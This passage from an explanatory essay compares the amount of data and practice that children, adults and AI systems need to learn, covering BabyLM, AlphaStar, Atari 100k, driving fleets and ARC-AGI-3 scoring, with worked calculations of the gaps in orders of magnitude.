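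The small models also can't reliably learn in context. Charpentier and colleagues had hoped to replace some fine-tuning tests with instructions in the model's input, but concluded that robust in-context learning doesn't emerge from so little data. They cite research in which the parts of a network needed for in-context learning form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Frank notes that even a child who has heard relatively little language can learn the rules of a new board game at school. Dividing 2.5 billion by Frank's high estimate for a five-year-old, and 5 billion by the low one, gives a gap of 1.6 to 2.9 orders of magnitude. This is a minimum, because a model with the necessary parts might still be unable to learn the board game.

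Choosing the better of two sentences is also easier than producing one. In August 2026, Frank told *MIT Technology Review* that toddlers start producing sentences after hearing 10 to 30 million words, while GPT-2 trained on 30 million words is a "nonsense generator" (Wilkins, 2026, *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*).

Progress in the contest has been uneven. The organisers retrained GPT-BERT under the 2025 limits, and in the 100-million-word track it averaged up to 63.0 on the language tasks, while the winning entry averaged 58.4. In the 10-million-word track, the winner averaged 58.3 and GPT-BERT 57.3. According to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026), the 2026 round keeps both word limits and adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

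### Whether children get better words

Perhaps children need fewer words because the words they hear are better suited to learning. Adults often speak to them in short, simple sentences about things in view, and respond to what they say. If this explained the gap, a model trained on such speech should need fewer words than one trained on an encyclopedia.

The evidence that language models learn grammar better from speech to children than from other text is weak. *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained on speech to children with models trained on Wikipedia. It found no consistent advantage for either across English, French and German, two training methods and three grammar tests. In the comparison Bazin and colleagues describe, GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of either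 kind had the same BLiMP score. Another study they review found that models trained on a collection of mostly spoken language did better on rarer constructions, but at most 40% of that collection was speech to children. Giving models simple material before difficult material, as parents and schools do with children, hasn't consistently helped either.

These experiments use transcripts, which leave out tone of voice, gestures and whatever the child was looking at, so they can't rule out that children benefit from those. But speech addressed to children may matter less than English-speaking researchers assume. Bazin and colleagues point to a study of the Tsimane, a people in Bolivia who farm and forage, whose children hear very little speech addressed to them.

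The 2025 contest included a track for learning through interaction. In the winning entry, a small model wrote continuations of stories, and a much larger Llama model scored them for coherence, readability and creativity. The small model was then trained on the scores by reinforcement learning. It averaged 54.4 on the language tasks, well below the 63.0 that GPT-BERT achieved from text alone. This result counts against the theory that conversation makes children efficient learners, although a score for a short story is not much like a parent's reply.

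### Training on one child's recordings

Most BabyLM models learn from written text or transcripts, which are already divided into words, whereas a baby has to find the words in a continuous stream of sound. Raviv and colleagues trained models on this harder problem, using recordings from microphones and cameras that ran for 12 to 14 hours a day in children's homes. They trained a separate model for each of eight children on the 6 to 27 million words spoken around that child, in the order they occurred.

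The model starts with no built-in information about words or speech sounds. One part learns to divide the audio into units of 20 milliseconds, and another learns to predict which unit comes next. The researchers counted a word as learned once the model had confidently predicted almost the whole sound of the word at least 15 times. They measured the child's vocabulary by asking caregivers every month which words on a standard checklist the child understood.

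The two vocabularies grew at a very similar pace. At 12 months, one girl understood 97 of the 649 words on the list and her model had learned 91. Across the eight children, the model reached each stage of vocabulary growth an average of 22 days before or after the child did. If the count includes only the words spoken around the child, the gap is zero.

However, the model went over speech from earlier days at the end of each simulated day, and it learned words poorly unless it processed the equivalent of 25 to 30 days' speech per day. Counting all of this as experience makes the gap 1.4 to 1.5 orders of magnitude. Children may also replay the day's events in their sleep, but nobody knows how often, so it is unclear how much of the model's repetition to subtract.

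When trained on 30% of each day's recordings, the girl's model learned only 80 of the 649 words by 24 months, and with 10% it learned none. This suggests that training models on a few hours of recordings can make children look more efficient than they are, because the recordings miss most of what the children heard.

The zero does not prove that machines can learn as efficiently as babies. The researchers adjusted the amount of replay, the learning rate and the number of words between updates to fit each child, which accounts for some of the agreement in timing. They also replaced the noisy recordings with clean synthetic speech made from transcripts. Most importantly, the model learned to predict how words sound, whereas a child who understands "ball" also connects the word to the object and can fetch one.

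Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University tried to teach a model what words refer to. They used video from a camera that Sam, an Australian boy, wore on his head for about two hours a week from the age of six months to around two years. According to Portside, the 61 hours of video covered roughly 1% of his waking life and contained 250,000 words. The researchers trained the model to match the words to the video frames that accompanied them and not to other frames.

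The researchers then gave the model a word and four pictures to choose from, so guessing would score 25%. According to PsyPost's *AI autonomously learns language through the experience of a single child*, the model was right 61.6% of the time on 22 concepts from Sam's own videos, close to the score of CLIP, a model trained on far more data. It scored 34.7% on pictures from elsewhere.

Brenden Lake, the senior author, told Scientific American that current models don't need as much input as they get to make meaningful generalisations. The experiment supports this for the names of common objects, but it doesn't show that the model learned as efficiently as Sam, even though it had a hundredth of his experience. A two-year-old typically understands hundreds of words, including many for things one can't photograph, and easily recognises a ball in someone else's house, whereas the model scored less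 than ten percentage points above chance on unfamiliar pictures.

### Do sight and sound count as data?

Frank lists sensory experience as one of three possible reasons why children need so few words, along with social interaction and what evolution built into the brain. The AI researcher Yann LeCun goes further and argues that children don't learn from little data. A young child has taken in more information through the eyes than the largest language models have read, and LeCun concludes that text alone won't produce human-level intelligence.

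The argument rests on counting bytes. By a common estimate, the human senses receive about 10⁹ bits (125 megabytes) a second, mostly through the eyes. An 18-year-old has been awake for about 380 million seconds and so has received some 47,000 terabytes. DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens, at about four bytes each, come to 130 terabytes. By this count, the person has had about 360 times as much data as the model.

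Chollet replies that most of this visual input is redundant, because what we see changes little from one moment to the next and neighbouring points in a scene tend to look alike. It can therefore be compressed enormously with little loss, as video files are, and Chollet puts the compressed rate at under 1 megabyte a second.

The table shows how the gap between an 18-year-old and DeepSeek's model changes with the counting method. It uses 100 billion tokens for sights and sounds, a figure from the middle of Patel's range.

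| What counts as the person's experience | Person | Model | Gap (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 200 million | 33 trillion tokens | 5.2 |
| Sights and sounds, in tokens | 100 billion | 33 trillion tokens | 2.5 |
| Visual input at 1 megabyte a second | 380 terabytes | 130 terabytes | −0.5 |
| Raw input to the senses | 47,000 terabytes | 130 terabytes | −2.6 |

Chollet's reply lowers LeCun's figure by about two orders of magnitude, but it doesn't restore the gap found by counting words. At the full megabyte a second, the person still has almost three times as much data as the model. Chollet gives only an upper limit, so the true rate could be much lower. But the rate would have to be about two bytes a second, hardly enough to describe a scene, to bring the gap back to 5.2 orders of magnitude.

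Still, the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much someone could learn. Compression removes repetition but leaves many details irrelevant to the task, such as the exact pattern of leaves on a tree. Chollet's definition of experience includes only new information relevant to the skill. Watching a ball roll under a sofa may help a child learn what "under" means, but it probably does little to teach the past tense of "bring". The sensory argument is therefore stronger for knowledge of objects and places, where the small text-only models do badly, than for grammar.

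Pictures have so far not helped language models trained on few words, though one might expect them to if seeing helped as much as the byte count suggests. A paper in the *Proceedings of the First BabyLM Workshop* confirms earlier findings that models trained on both images and text do worse on language-only tests than models trained on text alone. In the 2025 contest, only one team entered the track for images and text, and its model scored below the organisers' baselines. These results may reflect the limits of current methods more than the value of sight. Entrants had to use image features that the organisers had computed in advance, which Charpentier and colleagues think may have held the models back. Captioned photographs also lack the movement and continuity of what a child sees.

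### Evidence from blind and deafblind people

People who are blind from birth miss most of the 10⁹ bits a second, yet they learn to speak, reason and work in demanding professions. Patel concludes that the billions of sensory tokens don't make people intelligent. This is a strong objection to the raw byte count. If the volume of visual data explained why children need so few words, blind children would need vastly more than sighted children do, but they don't.

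The case of blind children is a weaker objection to the idea that people need some sensory experience, because a blind child can still feel the shape of a cup, hear where a voice comes from and find out what happens when the cup falls. These experiences contain far fewer bits than sight, but the child may learn many of the same things about objects and space from them.

Deafblind people provide a more severe test. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, began to learn words at six when a teacher spelled them into her hand, and later graduated from college and wrote books. Her case shows that someone can gain a full command of language mainly through touch. But she had seen and heard for a year and a half, had a private teacher for much of her life, and was exceptional. Evidence from people born deafblind is harder to interpret, because the conditions that cause deafblindness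 from birth often affect the brain as well.

Patel also argues that deaf people who sign and read take in far less than 200 million words and are no less intelligent for it, which would make the gap larger than 5.2. The claim about quantity is less convincing, because a deaf child with fluent signing parents may well see as many signs as other children hear words. Deaf children whose families don't sign can get very little language in their early years, and many have lasting difficulties with grammar.

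## Counting hours of practice: video games and driving

People don't learn to drive or to play a video game mainly from words, so comparisons for skills like these usually count hours of practice. Training hours are the time that a learner's practice would take at normal speed. If a computer runs a game at ten times its normal speed for an hour, the learner gets ten training hours. The 45,000 years that OpenAI Five spent on Dota 2 is a figure of this kind. For a program that acts in steps, the calculation is:

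training hours = steps of practice × seconds of play per step ÷ 3,600

In one way, hours of practice are easier to compare than words and tokens, because a person and a machine can play the same game at the same pace.

Hours of practice are also easy to confuse with hours of elapsed time or computer time. AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019, trained for 44 days, or 1,056 hours. *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (2022) multiplies this by AlphaStar's 12 agents and the 32 chips that each of them used, which gives about 405,000 chip-hours and a cost of $3.2 million. Neither the 1,056 hours nor the chip-hours measure how much StarCraft AlphaStar played. It played many games at once, so in those 44 days it played far more StarCraft than a person could in a lifetime, even though someone who practises three hours a day would need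 almost a year to reach 1,056 hours.

### How much StarCraft AlphaStar played

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. A game takes about ten minutes. Commentators have variously put AlphaStar's playing time at 200, 13,300 and 60,000 years.

The figure of 200 years comes from DeepMind's January 2019 blog post *AlphaStar*, which says that each agent experienced "up to 200 years" of play during 14 days of training. This preliminary version of AlphaStar played only one of the game's three factions, on a single map. It beat two professional players, Grzegorz Komincz and Dario Wünsch, by five games to none each.

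The version that reached Grandmaster, the top league, came out in October 2019. According to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019), each agent first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games. At ten minutes per game, that is 18.5 years of play. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), a paper on learning from such recordings, puts the average game at 11 minutes and counts each recording twice, once for each player, which would make the total about 41 years.

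The agents then trained by reinforcement learning, playing against one another. Each faction had one main agent and three others trained to find weaknesses in their opponents. DeepMind's David Silver compared the approach to boxers choosing sparring partners, according to Fortune's *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game StarCraft 2* (2019).

Vinyals and colleagues don't give the total in years, but it follows from their technical details. The training program processed about 50,000 steps a second for each agent and used every step twice, so 25,000 of them were new. A step covered an average of 0.369 seconds of the game. The calculation, which *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* works through in a footnote, is:

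25,000 steps per second × 0.369 seconds × 44 days ≈ 1,100 years for each agent

1,100 years × 12 agents ≈ 13,300 years

Fortune nevertheless gives 200 years for the 44-day version, as does Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI*, which attributes the estimate to Vinyals. This figure is hard to reconcile with the paper. Even at the preliminary version's pace of 200 years in 14 days, an agent would have played for about 630 years in 44 days, and DeepMind had by then doubled the number of chips per agent. People were most likely still repeating the January figure.

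The 60,000-year figure comes from Yarrow Bouchard, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum. The paper's numbers don't support a total that high. Even counting each step twice, because the program used it twice, gives only 26,700 years for all 12 agents.

For a comparison with one person, 1,100 years is a better figure than 13,300. Each agent played 16,000 matches at the same time, and those hours should be added up because they all went into training one network. The 12 agents were separate networks that each learned from their own games, so their hours should not be added together. A human StarCraft player also benefits from opponents who have practised for years, but nobody adds the opponents' practice to the player's own. The 13,300 years are what DeepMind had to generate to produce three strong agents, one for each faction.

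The recorded human games are at most a few percent of an agent's total, but they affected its skill far more than that share suggests. In a smaller experiment, Vinyals and colleagues trained one agent without any human data. It reached a rating of 149, well below the 418 of the game's built-in "very easy" opponent. An agent that used human data throughout reached 1,540. Adding up hours gives an hour of a good player's games the same weight as an hour of random play, though a beginner can learn much more from the good player's games.

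### How much faster people learn StarCraft

Bouchard calculated that people learn StarCraft II more than 2,500 times faster than AlphaStar did, as part of an argument that human-level AI is a long way off. The calculation assumes that a professional has played for 16 hours a day from birth to age 35, or 23 years of play in total. Dividing AlphaStar's 60,000 years of play by 23 gives about 2,600.

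Bouchard deliberately exaggerated the human figure to keep the ratio cautious. The first StarCraft came out in 1998, so even someone who had kept to this schedule since its release would have played for only 14 years by 2019. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* says that a person can become competitive in well under a year (8,760 hours) of play. The table shows the gap in orders of magnitude for both human figures.

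| What is counted for AlphaStar | Years of play | Gap if a person needs 23 years | Gap if a person needs 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, January version | up to 200 | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| One agent, October version | 1,100 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| All 12 agents, October version | 13,300 | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| Bouchard's figure | 60,000 | 3.4 | 4.8 |

Correcting only the estimate of AlphaStar's practice would cut Bouchard's ratio from 2,600 to 48. Correcting the human estimate as well raises it back to 1,100 or more, because hardly anyone needs 23 years of continuous play to become good. Bouchard's two overestimates largely cancel out, and a gap of about three orders of magnitude is a reasonable estimate for one agent and one person.

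This gap also depends on the level of skill. After imitation alone, AlphaStar ranked above 84% of human players. It needed 27 days of further training, or about 680 years of play per agent, to enter the top 0.5%. After 44 days it ranked above 99.8% of players, so that last small improvement took more than 400 additional years of play per agent.

AlphaStar's rating may also overstate its skill. It played anonymously, and Vinyals and colleagues note that their test doesn't measure how well it would hold up against opponents who could study it over many games. Human grandmasters play the same rivals repeatedly and have to adapt. If the standard included that ability, AlphaStar might not have reached it, in which case the ratio would be undefined.

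### Two hours of Atari

DeepMind had little reason to limit practice, because a computer can run thousands of StarCraft matches. Other researchers restrict practice with the Atari 100k benchmark, which gives a program 100,000 actions in each of 26 Atari games. Each action lasts four frames, so 100,000 actions amount to 400,000 frames, or just under two hours of play per game. An early DeepMind network beat professional game testers at 47% of a different set of Atari games, but it needed hundreds of hours of play, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of researchers.

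EfficientZero V2 learns more from two hours of practice by building a world model, a simulation of the game in which it can try out actions. The system, described in *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), has four neural networks. The first compresses the screen into a short list of numbers, called the state. The second takes a state and an action and predicts the next state and the reward, such as points scored. The third, the policy network, suggests actions. The fourth estimates a state's value, the reward likely to follow from it.

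Before each move, the program picks a few candidate actions and uses the prediction network to work out what might follow from each. It then drops the less promising half and examines the rest further, repeating this until one action is left. It makes that move in the real game and stores what happened.

Training adjusts all four networks together. The prediction network learns to match the rewards and states that actually followed. The policy network learns to suggest straight away the actions that the search found by looking ahead, so the next search starts from better candidates. The program also goes back to stored positions and searches from them again with its improved networks. It then uses the average estimate from the imagined futures as a new target for the old position's value:

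target value = sum of the estimates from N imagined futures ÷ N

A single real move can therefore be useful many times, much as a chess player who has improved can learn something new from an old game.

Researchers usually report Atari results on a scale where random play scores 0 and the human baseline scores 1:

normalised score = (program − random play) ÷ (human − random play)

EfficientZero V2 has a mean of 2.43 and a median of 1.29 over the 26 games. The mean is so much higher because a few very large wins pull it up. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* lists some of the raw scores, rounded here:

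| Game | EfficientZero V2 | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Climber | 112,000 | 36,000 |
| Asterix | 62,000 | 8,500 |
| Demon Attack | 23,000 | 2,000 |
| Alien | 1,500 | 7,100 |
| Seaquest | 2,000 | 42,000 |
| Private Eye | 100 | 70,000 |

The program beat the human baseline in 15 of the games. In nine others, including the last three in the table, people outscored every deep reinforcement learning program in the comparison. The program does best in fast games that award points often. It does badly when points are rare, when it must explore a large maze systematically, or when an action earns points only much later. In Private Eye, for instance, a program that acts at random almost never scores, so it has little to learn from.

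Like ARC, the benchmark fixes the amount of experience and compares skill, so it doesn't give a ratio of hours for most games. In the 15 games that the program won, two hours was enough to match the human score, so the gap in hours is small or negative unless the person reached that score much faster. For Private Eye, the results show only that the program needs more than two hours. DeepMind's Agent57, which rewards itself for finding new situations, eventually beat the human benchmark in all 57 games of a larger set, without a two-hour limit. The hard games therefore have a ratio too, but measuring it requires a longer test.

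Averaging across games would be misleading. The program scored a twentieth of the human baseline in Seaquest, but a reader who saw only its median of 1.29 might conclude that machines now learn Atari games slightly better than people do.

### Minecraft from recordings

Dreamer 4, a 2025 system by Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap, learned Minecraft without playing the real game. Players in Minecraft dig for materials and turn them into tools. Dreamer 4's task was to find a diamond, which takes thousands of actions in a sensible order, because the player needs wood to make the first tools and better tools to reach and mine the diamond.

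*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes how Dreamer 4 first learned a world model from 2,500 hours of video recordings that included the players' mouse and keyboard actions. It then practised by reinforcement learning entirely inside this world model, with rewards based on labels in the recordings that marked events such as picking up an item. Dreamer 4 was the first system to get diamonds from recordings alone, and it clearly outperformed earlier systems that had used 100 times as much data.

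The agent's training hours are 2,500 if we count the recordings, or zero if we count only its own play in the real game. 2,500 is the more sensible choice, because we would count 2,500 hours of studying Minecraft videos as experience for a person. If we assume that a newcomer needs 25 hours to find a first diamond, the gap is 2.0 orders of magnitude. Finding a diamond at all is a lower standard than finding one reliably, as practised players do.

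When the researchers gave the system all 2,500 hours of video but the players' mouse and keyboard actions for only 100 of them, the world model still learned most of what it needed to predict the effects of actions. People also learn a good deal from watching others before touching the controls. Counting only the 100 hours with actions would reduce the gap to 0.6, but the system could not have built its world model from those hours alone.

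### A teenager's lessons and a fleet's mileage

Learning to drive is probably the most popular example of the gap. A teenager can learn in 20 to 30 hours. By 2026, Waymo's driverless cars had covered about 200 million miles on public roads, and Tesla's customers had driven 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving system. At an average of 25 miles an hour, 30 hours of practice is 750 miles. The table compares each fleet's mileage with that figure, and using 20 hours instead would add 0.2 orders of magnitude to each gap.

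| What is counted | Miles | Gap to the teenager (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, driverless on public roads | 200 million | 5.4 |
| Waymo, simulated | billions | more than 6 |
| Tesla, with supervised self-driving | 10 billion | 7.1 |

Only the simulated miles measure training, since the road miles measure how much people have used the finished products. If Waymo stopped improving its software, its cars would keep adding miles without learning anything, and the apparent gap would keep growing. Likewise, a 50-year-old who has driven 400,000 miles didn't need them all to pass a driving test.

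Some of the road miles go into training, but a fleet's total doesn't show how many. Tesla builds its simulator from video that its customers' cars record. An uneventful hour on a motorway may be of little use for this, while a few seconds of a child running into the road could be valuable. A company could therefore train on much less data than its mileage suggests. It could also train on more, since cars can record useful video while a person is driving.

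The simulated miles have a different problem, which is that many of them overlap. Waymo's simulator is a world model based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system that generates interactive environments. It produces the camera and laser readings that a car would receive, and it can show the driving software the same junction in rain, at night and with a cyclist in the way. These variations are useful, but a billion simulated miles don't contain a billion miles' worth of new situations.

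The standards of skill also differ. After 30 hours, a teenager is still a beginner. Waymo's cars have to drive with nobody at the wheel, and a company with thousands of cars will meet rare emergencies that most beginners never see. But Tesla's supervised system still requires a driver to watch the road. A fair comparison would use the amount of training the software needed before it could drive as well as a new driver, which the mileage figures don't show. The 30 hours also leave out everything the teenager learned before the first lesson.

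In a discussion under *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, its author guesses, with about 60% confidence, that a hugely enlarged version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. If the two years are continuous, that is 17,500 hours, or 2.8 orders of magnitude more than the teenager's 30. Nobody has built such a system, so this is only a guess, but it estimates the relevant quantity, the driving needed to reach a human level. The gap it implies is far smaller than the 5 to 7 orders of magnitude that come from dividing fleet mileage by driving lessons.

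### Whether imagined practice counts

The two hours of Atari don't include the moves that EfficientZero V2 only imagined. If it imagined 50 moves for every real one (an invented ratio), counting them would add 100 hours of play and widen the gap by 1.7 orders of magnitude.

Steven Byrnes, who researches how the brain's learning methods might apply to AI, thinks that games a program simulates internally should still count when comparing machines with people. His example is AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself Go and chess and, by his count, trained on 40 million games. If someone showed that AlphaZero needed only 100 games in the outside world to learn the rules and could have simulated the other 39,999,900 internally, Byrnes would find that interesting, but he would still consider the 40 million very important for understanding the system.

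The comparison depends heavily on how many games are counted for the machine. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* estimates that the Go champion Lee Sedol has played about 50,000 games in his life. If the machine's count is 40 million, it used about 800 times as many games as Lee (2.9 orders of magnitude), but if the count were 100, Lee would have used about 500 times as many as the machine (2.7 orders of magnitude).

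People also rehearse mentally. A Go player thinks through moves that never reach the board, and the count of 50,000 games leaves these out. One could therefore reply that if imagined games count for the machine, they should count for Lee too. Byrnes accepts that people do this, but argues that it doesn't give them extra time. Someone playing chess in their head has stopped paying attention to their surroundings, so the imagined game replaces other experience. On this view, a person's real and imagined practice must together fit into a lifetime, a limit that doesn't apply to machines.

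Another participant in the discussion suggests that most human rehearsal could be unconscious, and orders of magnitude faster than real events. Byrnes finds this implausible. To match one AlphaStar agent's 1,100 years of practice, a 20-year-old would have to have rehearsed StarCraft day and night since birth at 55 times normal speed. Conscious rehearsal can't come close to that. Unconscious rehearsal would have to be much faster than that, because the brain presumably has other things to rehearse and most players don't start in infancy. Unconscious rehearsal is a more plausible explanation for a gap of one or two orders of magnitude.

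Chollet's formula supports leaving out imagined games, because it counts only new information and a program computes an imagined game from what it already has. But the same argument would exclude nearly all of AlphaZero's practice, since AlphaZero starts with the rules of Go and produces its games by playing against itself. Its experience would then be close to zero, and the formula couldn't explain why it needed millions of games to become strong.

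An agent doesn't always learn as much from an imagined hour as from a real one, either. StarCraft agents practise in the game itself, so their matches follow the real rules. A learned world model makes mistakes, which add up as it predicts further ahead. DreamerV3, a predecessor of Dreamer 4, imagines 15 steps at a time, and Wang and colleagues suspect that even this may be too many.

Whether to include imagined practice therefore depends on the purpose of the comparison. A company training a robot that breaks things or wears out cares mostly about real hours, so EfficientZero V2's two hours are the relevant figure. Someone who wants to know whether a machine learns as efficiently as a brain also needs to count the imagined hours for both, but nobody has a good estimate for the brain.

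## Counting actions in unfamiliar games: ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 measures the adaptation gap directly by giving already trained models and adults games they have never seen. Studies that count hours of Atari or StarCraft instead look at programs that trained for that game. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, launched the test in March 2026 and scores models by how many actions they need compared with people. The best model at launch scored about 0.5%. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was finishing levels in about half as many actions as a typical successful human player.

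### Games without instructions

Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells, in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The model's prompt says only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win and how to reply. The player has to try things, notice what changes, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

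Each game has at least six levels. The first is so easy that random play sometimes gets through it, and later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers avoided letters, numbers, recognisable objects such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". They also checked that the games differed from one another. Two games were probably too similar if a single program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

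The foundation made 25 of the 135 games public as a demonstration. It uses another 55, the semi-private set, to test commercial models, and keeps the remaining 55 for its annual competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

### The scoring rule

The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency. An action is a move that affects the game, so reasoning and tool use inside the model don't count. For each level a model completes, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives this rule:

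level score = (human baseline ÷ model's actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

(The formula in the technical report applies the 1.15 limit before squaring, which would allow a score of 1.32, but the report's text also gives the maximum as 115%.)

ARC Prize sets the baseline at the median number of actions taken by first-time players who completed the level. If the number of players is even, it uses the higher of the two middle counts. Suppose five people complete a level in 18, 22, 25, 31 and 60 actions. The baseline is 25, and a model that takes 40 actions scores (25 ÷ 40)² = 39%. The table shows other results for the same level, with the gap in orders of magnitude.

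| Model's actions | Level score | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 115% (the maximum) | −0.1 |
| 25 | 100% | 0 |
| 40 | 39% | 0.2 |
| 125 | 4% | 0.7 |
| Not finished after 125 | 0% | no value |

To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. The last row reflects this rule.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1 to 5 and add up to 15, so a score of 39% on level 4 adds 4 ÷ 15 × 39 = 10.4 percentage points to the game score. A model can't make up for unfinished levels by playing the others very efficiently, because its game score can't exceed the weighted share of levels it completed. The overall score is the average of all the game scores.

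A low score therefore can't be converted into a ratio of actions. A model that cleared only the first level of a six-level game, at human efficiency, would score 1 ÷ 21, or 4.8%, for that game. If it did this in one game out of ten and cleared no levels in the others, its overall score would be about 0.5%. That score wouldn't mean the model needed 200 times as many actions as a person, because the test can't measure a gap larger than a factor of about five (0.7 orders of magnitude) on any level.

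High scores are also hard to interpret. A model reaches the maximum for a level once it uses about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, so a model slightly more efficient than people can get the same score as one that is ten times more efficient.

### Who set the human baseline

ARC Prize tested people in 90-minute sessions at a centre in San Francisco. According to the technical report, 486 participants made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. They were members of the public with no special training, and received $115 to $140 per session plus $5 for each game they solved. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings* explains that only a person's first run at a game counts, because later runs would measure memory as well as learning. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

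The original baseline was the second-best of ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize replaced it with the median in April 2026, partly because luck had too much influence. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make the lowest number of actions impossible to achieve, however well someone played afterwards. This change and the higher maximum for each level together raised scores by about half a percentage point.

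ARC Prize often says that humans can solve 100% of the games, by which it means that at least two people solved each one. A typical person solves far fewer. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games, of which 145, or 42%, ended with every level complete. All ten people who tried the game r11l solved it, but only two of twelve solved sp80. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the same logs that the average tester would score 48%.

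The baseline leaves out everyone who failed to complete the level. On the last level of sp80, it is the action count of the slower of the only two people who got that far. The choice of games also favours people, because ARC Prize revised or rejected any game that fewer than two testers could solve but had no similar rule to remove games that only people could solve.

On the other hand, the testers were newcomers, and keen puzzle players might well have needed fewer actions. A model that beats the baseline has learned a level in fewer actions than a typical person who finished it, but not necessarily in fewer than the best players.

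### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

ARC Prize first tested the format in 2025, in a 30-day contest with six games. The winning system, from the AI company Tufa Labs, scored 12.58%. It used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the screen, and explored in search of a winning combination.

Large language models did much worse when the full test came out. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best score on the semi-private games was 0.51% in March 2026. The next two models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 of their games and finds that the models often recognised what a single action did but drew the wrong conclusion from it about how the game worked.

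Scores then rose quickly. The table combines figures from ARC Prize's *Results*, its report on GPT-6 Astra, and the competition results it released on 4 December 2026, which Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter, which ARC Prize introduced in September, preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and summarises long histories.

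| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Only the strongest models do this well. In October, Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8%, and a small DeepSeek model scored 5.8%, although the DeepSeek model solved 94.5% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. Tufa Labs won the 2026 competition with an offline system that scored 72.56% on the private games. Nobody has yet won the competition's $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3.

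### The adaptation gap on these games

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the number of actions Astra took on each level with the human baseline. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Astra therefore needed about half as many actions, so the adaptation gap on these games has reversed, to −0.3 orders of magnitude.

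The leading language models tend either to fail or, once they have worked out the rules, to play about as efficiently as a person. The very low scores in the spring therefore came mostly from levels the models never finished. ARC Prize had expected models to learn to solve the games but need far more exploration than people, which is still true of programs that search by brute force.

The number of actions is also an imperfect measure of how much experience a learner needed, because it includes the moves required to carry out a solution. Including those moves makes the gap between two learners look smaller than it is, whichever one is ahead. Suppose a level takes 30 actions for someone who already knows the rules, and on a first run a person finishes it in 50 and a model in 40. The model used 0.8 times as many actions as the person in total, but only half as many for exploration (10 compared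 with 20). If the model had taken 230 actions, it would have used 4.6 times as many as the person in total, but 10 times as many for exploration (200 compared with 20).

None of this measures the training gap, because ARC-AGI-3 counts actions only from the first move of a new game. Astra's training gap could still be as large as that of DeepSeek's model.

### How much depends on the harness

The two September scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from the same model on the same games. OpenAI had found a similar effect in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% after the company changed two settings.

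The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A full grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the history could hold only about 42 grids. People need around 50 actions for the sixth level of one public game. OpenAI's settings kept the reasoning and summarized older messages instead of deleting them.

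The Provider Adapter seems fairer than the Standard harness for comparing models with people, because the human testers remembered their own thoughts from one move to the next. They would presumably have done worse if they had forgotten everything except their notes. However, the Standard harness treats every company's model alike, and ARC Prize believes that a future human-level AI should manage with it. One could also object that a model that needs special software hasn't really learned to play.

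Even Astra's Standard score of 62.7% may be above the human average. OpenAI estimates 48% for the average tester, and Astra played the private games, which are harder for people too. The harness doesn't explain all of the progress, since GPT-5.6 Sol, with its reasoning preserved, reached only 38.3% on the easier public games.

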